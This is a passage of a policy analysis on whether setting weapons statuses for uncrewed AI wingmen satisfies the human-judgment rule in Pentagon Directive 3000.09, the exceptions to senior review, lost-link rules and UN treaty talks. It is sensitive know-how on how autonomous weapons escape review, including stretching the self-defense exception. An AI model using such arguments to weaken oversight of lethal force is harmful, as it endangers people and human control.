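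The Air Force's stated policy would remove most of this choice. If only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, a wingman that can't reach an operator can't fire, even to save itself, which is stricter than weapons hold. An enemy with a good jammer could then keep the wingmen from firing, and the main protection would be a link that is hard to break. The Pentagon also has a design rule for weapons that lose communications.

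Keeping the wingman close to the pilot makes their radio link harder to jam. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the pilot's transmitter delivers a signal 100 times as strong from ten miles as from 100, and a jammer has to overcome that stronger signal. But a wingman that must stay within ten miles of the pilot can't scout far ahead or take on the most dangerous positions alone.

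## Whether setting a status counts as human judgment under US policy

If a commander sets weapons free and an uncrewed wingman's software then selects an aircraft and fires, a person has authorized force, but nobody has decided to shoot down that particular aircraft. Whether US policy accepts this depends mainly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomy in weapons. The latest edition with a known text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012.

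A newer edition of the directive may exist. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had already written to the defense secretary about the risks of a rushed rewrite, asking what would protect US and allied forces if the rewrite shortened testing or limited the use of human judgment.

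The central rule in the 2023 text requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023) notes that this wording is unchanged from 2012 and has been a centerpiece of the US position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for again leaving the wording ambiguous. The text's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate".

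Setting a weapons control status may count as human judgment because the rule covers the judgment of commanders as well as operators and does not require anyone to approve each shot. Officials who review a new autonomous weapon must check that people can exercise judgment in its "planning and employment processes", so a decision made before takeoff can count. But "appropriate" could still mean that more dangerous tasks require more judgment.

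### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire.

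A specific group has to be discrete, so a particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies but "all aircraft of this model" does not. If a pilot orders a wingman to attack a particular flight of four bombers, the wingman acts as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if its software decides which bomber to hit first.

These definitions give the following results for a wingman:

| Status and arrangement | Who selects the target | Likely class |
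|---|---|---|
| Any status, if the pilot must approve each shot | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Hold, with a direct order against one track or flight | The person giving the order | Semi-autonomous |
| Hold, with self-defense that needs no approval | Software | Autonomous |
| Tight, when a person labels tracks hostile | Arguable | Depends on what the label means |
| Tight, when software labels tracks hostile | Software | Autonomous |
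| Free | Software | Autonomous |

A wingman can be an autonomous weapon even under weapons hold, because the self-defense exception lets its software determine that an aircraft is attacking and shoot at it. To keep the wingman semi-autonomous under hold, its designers would have to require an operator's approval before it fires in self-defense.

Weapons tight is the hardest status to classify. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". A controller who labels a track hostile normally describes what it is but doesn't decide that a particular wingman should shoot it. If the controller labels 30 tracks hostile to keep the air picture current and a wingman attacks three of them, the wingman's software has selected those three. But if everyone involved understands the label as an instruction to fire, the controller has arguably selected the target.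 The controller may also not meet the Department's definition of an "operator", a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

Weapons free is the clearer case because its permitted targets are anything in the area not identified as friendly, which is a general class rather than a discrete group.

The classification also depends on the aircraft and its intended use, so it does not change when a commander changes the status. When the Department decides whether a system needs senior review, it treats one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. A wingman built to carry out weapons free on its own would therefore count as autonomous even if every pilot kept it at hold.

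Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends largely on what the Pentagon says it intends. Just Security pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An uncrewed wingman might move from one class to the other when someone changes a single setting on a tablet.

This also limits the area air defense commander. The Department of Defense forbids theater commanders to use a weapon autonomously without the required approval. If the department had approved the wingmen only as semi-autonomous weapons, a sector could go to weapons free and the crewed fighters could act on it, but the wingmen would still need permission before each shot.

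CSIS warns that software directing a whole force may soon select targets and send orders to the aircraft. A wingman under weapons hold could then receive a "direct order" that no person had given. The 2023 definitions already require a person to select the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, but officials who look only at the aircraft might not notice that the order came from software. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the directing software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right.

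### Senior review and who can skip it

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

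The reviewers check the weapon's design, testing, legality, scope for human judgment and risk to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (listed in AGORA).

The Department of Defense excuses four kinds of system from senior review:

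- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that locally defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

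The two exceptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A cruise missile or a drone clearly qualifies. A crewed bomber is a less clear case because it is equipment with people inside, and the directive leaves the definition of materiel to the Pentagon's dictionary. If crewed aircraft do not qualify, an Aegis firing rule that allows the system to engage a bomber automatically falls outside the exceptions.

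A wingman that patrols 20 miles from a port and shoots at incoming cruise missiles while its pilot watches probably fits the second exception. The weapon need not be at the base it protects, because the Department includes "networked defense" from elsewhere. For the same reason, a wingman that flies beside a crewed fighter and shoots at missiles aimed at that fighter could also fit.

Suppose the wingman flies 150 miles ahead of the crewed fighters to find enemy jets and attack them first. It is not intercepting an attack or protecting anything local, so the second exception does not apply. If its software selects the targets, the wingman needs senior review.

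The third exception, however, does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be sudden or massed, so it could cover a wingman that defends itself or another wingman far forward. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exception made it easier to develop a lethal robot.

A program office could stretch it further by arguing that any enemy fighter within 60 miles threatens the wingman, so shooting first is defense. That reading would exempt much of what a wingman does in air combat from senior review. It would also give commanders more freedom to protect a drone than a ship with 300 sailors aboard, which the Department probably did not intend.

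Both exceptions also require supervision by an operator who can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the earlier example, a hold fire order sent by voice came too late to save a friendly jet. An operator who relied on voice orders to supervise an uncrewed wingman could not reliably intervene in time.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the Pentagon whether it had reviewed any autonomous weapons and got no clear answer. If the Air Force treats its wingmen as semi-autonomous, no senior review is necessary, but officials must document that decision before formal development and again before the aircraft enter service. Adding a weapons-free status later could require a review. An autonomous wingman that had already passed review could need another if a new company's software used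 algorithms substantially different from the approved ones.

### What happens when communications fail

The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and engage new targets by themselves after losing communications. The weapons could still attack targets that an authorized operator had already selected.

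The 2023 edition has no such rule. Its absence has limited effect, because a semi-autonomous weapon by definition engages only targets an operator has selected, even if the link fails, and the old rule did not cover autonomous weapons.

A general rule still requires weapons in both classes to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of their commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A wingman without a link can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

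But losing the link does not in itself trigger the rule. Suppose a commander orders weapons free in a box of airspace until 3 a.m., and the link fails at 2:40. At 2:50, an unknown aircraft appears while the wingman is still inside the box. One reading is that a shot would still fit the commander's intentions, so the wingman may fire. A stricter reading is that the commander intended weapons free only while someone could withdraw it. The commander could avoid this ambiguity by stating in the order whether weapons free still applies if the link is lost.

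The exceptions to senior review are stricter. The Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of a weapon "failure", and the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when it fails. On a strict reading, a wingman that keeps selecting targets after an enemy has jammed its link is not supervised, so its designers can't rely on either exception for supervised weapons. Of the lost-link designs in the previous section, the one that switches to weapons hold immediately comes closest to meeting this condition, provided the wingman also doesn't fire in self-defense.

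### The precedent of ships and missile batteries

Supporters of giving wingmen a status can point to precedent. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who signed the 2023 directive, said the military had used autonomous weapons "for decades", DefenseScoop reported. Her examples were Aegis destroyers and Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship or base.

The exceptions to senior review strengthen this argument. The Department exempts supervised defensive weapons from the extra approvals but still requires human judgment over their use, so it must believe that people can exercise enough judgment without approving each shot. If a captain can do this by choosing when to switch on a firing rule, a commander can probably do it, at least in some cases, by choosing a status.

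A status is also a deliberate order from a known person with the authority to give it, and that person can withdraw it. The Department of Defense wants controls that trained operators readily understand, that make clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and that let people switch functions on and off. The three statuses are a reasonable start because crews already know them.

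Setting a status can also involve more careful judgment than approving each shot. A commander who studies the flight schedule for an hour before setting weapons free over an empty stretch of sea may have thought harder about the risk to friendly aircraft than a pilot who approves eight requests in a minute.

### A weapon that moves and attacks

Critics can reply that ships and missile batteries defend a known place, usually for a short time, against something coming toward it. The crews can study local air routes and likely directions of attack. An uncrewed wingman moves, may attack first, and can meet aircraft that nobody considered when the commander set the status.

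A battery that can fire 30 nautical miles in every direction covers about 2,800 square nautical miles. A wingman with the same reach that flies 900 nautical miles in a straight line, which takes two hours at 450 knots, covers about 57,000 square nautical miles over the flight, or 20 times as much. Whoever sets the wingman's status has to know about the friendly and civilian traffic in that whole area.

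How long a status lasts has a similar effect. If a new track appears every two minutes, a ten-minute status covers about five aircraft the commander has not yet seen, and a four-hour status covers about 120. The commander makes one decision either way, but under the longer status it replaces many more decisions that a person might have made differently.

There is very little precedent for the proposal's combination of flying far forward and firing automatically under standing permission. Crewed fighters have long flown far forward under weapons tight and weapons free, but their pilots could notice when the order no longer suited the situation. Automatic weapons have long fired under standing permission, but mostly in defense of ships and bases.

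Familiar terms can also mislead. Pilots who know what weapons tight means to another pilot may not know that an uncrewed wingman treats any aircraft closing head-on within 50 kilometers as an attacker, as one did in the earlier example. Knowing the three definitions would not be enough, because the Department of Defense requires training that helps operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works and where it fails.

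Obeying the status also does not guarantee that a wingman meets the directive. The Department wants designers to minimize "unintended engagements", which include force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Under weapons free, a wingman could fire at a friendly jet with a broken transponder without violating the status, even though the commander did not intend to shoot down that jet. The Department accepts some of this risk, since it does not expect designers to prevent every error by making weapons that never fire.

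Supporters also point out that a status can be reversed. That depends on a working link and, as the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns showed, on someone acting in time.

### Limits on the order

Supporters can answer much of this by narrowing the order. A commander might authorize four wingmen to fire only at cruise missiles, inside a box 40 nautical miles on each side, for 20 minutes, with two shots before a person has to renew the permission. The box covers 1,600 square nautical miles, less than the battery covers in the example above. At one new track every two minutes, about ten unforeseen tracks would appear. These limits would remove most of the difference between the wingman and an Aegis ship.

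The commander could still require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft that might have a crew. This would prevent the most serious mistakes under the standing permission, as long as the software can tell a crewed aircraft from a missile, which it could not always do in 2003. Limits on the permission reduce the number of unforeseen situations, but they do not correct a wrong label within those limits.

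These limits also make the wingman less useful. An aircraft that may shoot only at missiles inside a small box cannot hunt enemy fighters far ahead of the pilot. But the limits do not have to apply to the whole flight. The wingman could travel and search freely, with standing permission to fire only in boxes that a commander had checked for friendly and civilian traffic.

Under the 2023 policy text, setting a status can count as human judgment. The case is strongest for a short, bounded permission to stop missiles. It is much weaker for an open-ended weapons free status given to an uncrewed wingman deep in enemy airspace, but the wording does not rule that out, so the senior reviewers would have to decide.

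### The UN draft

Diplomats in Geneva have considered similar limits for an international agreement. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Paragraph 36 of a draft before the treaty's expert group in September 2026 dealt with human judgment and control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

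The draft called for oversight by a responsible chain of command, which a status already has. It also listed limits on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements. A status can limit the type of target, time and space, but its standard definitions do not limit the number of engagements, so commanders would have to add that limit.

Another provision would let only a human change the system's target and mission parameters, which would stop a wingman from loosening its own status. Read literally, it might also stop the wingman from tightening its status after its IFF equipment failed, which would make friendly aircraft less safe. A sensible interpretation would let a person approve such changes before takeoff. The draft also required a way to deactivate or neutralize the weapon, which is hard to guarantee for an aircraft that has lost its link.

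Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the experts agreed that month on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. It is unclear whether paragraph 36 was kept unchanged. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to turn the elements into a binding protocol. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer later proposed spreading 30 days over 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

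The parties agreed to neither timetable. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they reached only a minimal consensus at the treaty's review conference in November and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The elements are therefore not binding, but an ally could still adopt them as national policy, and its officers might then refuse to set weapons free for American wingmen under their control.
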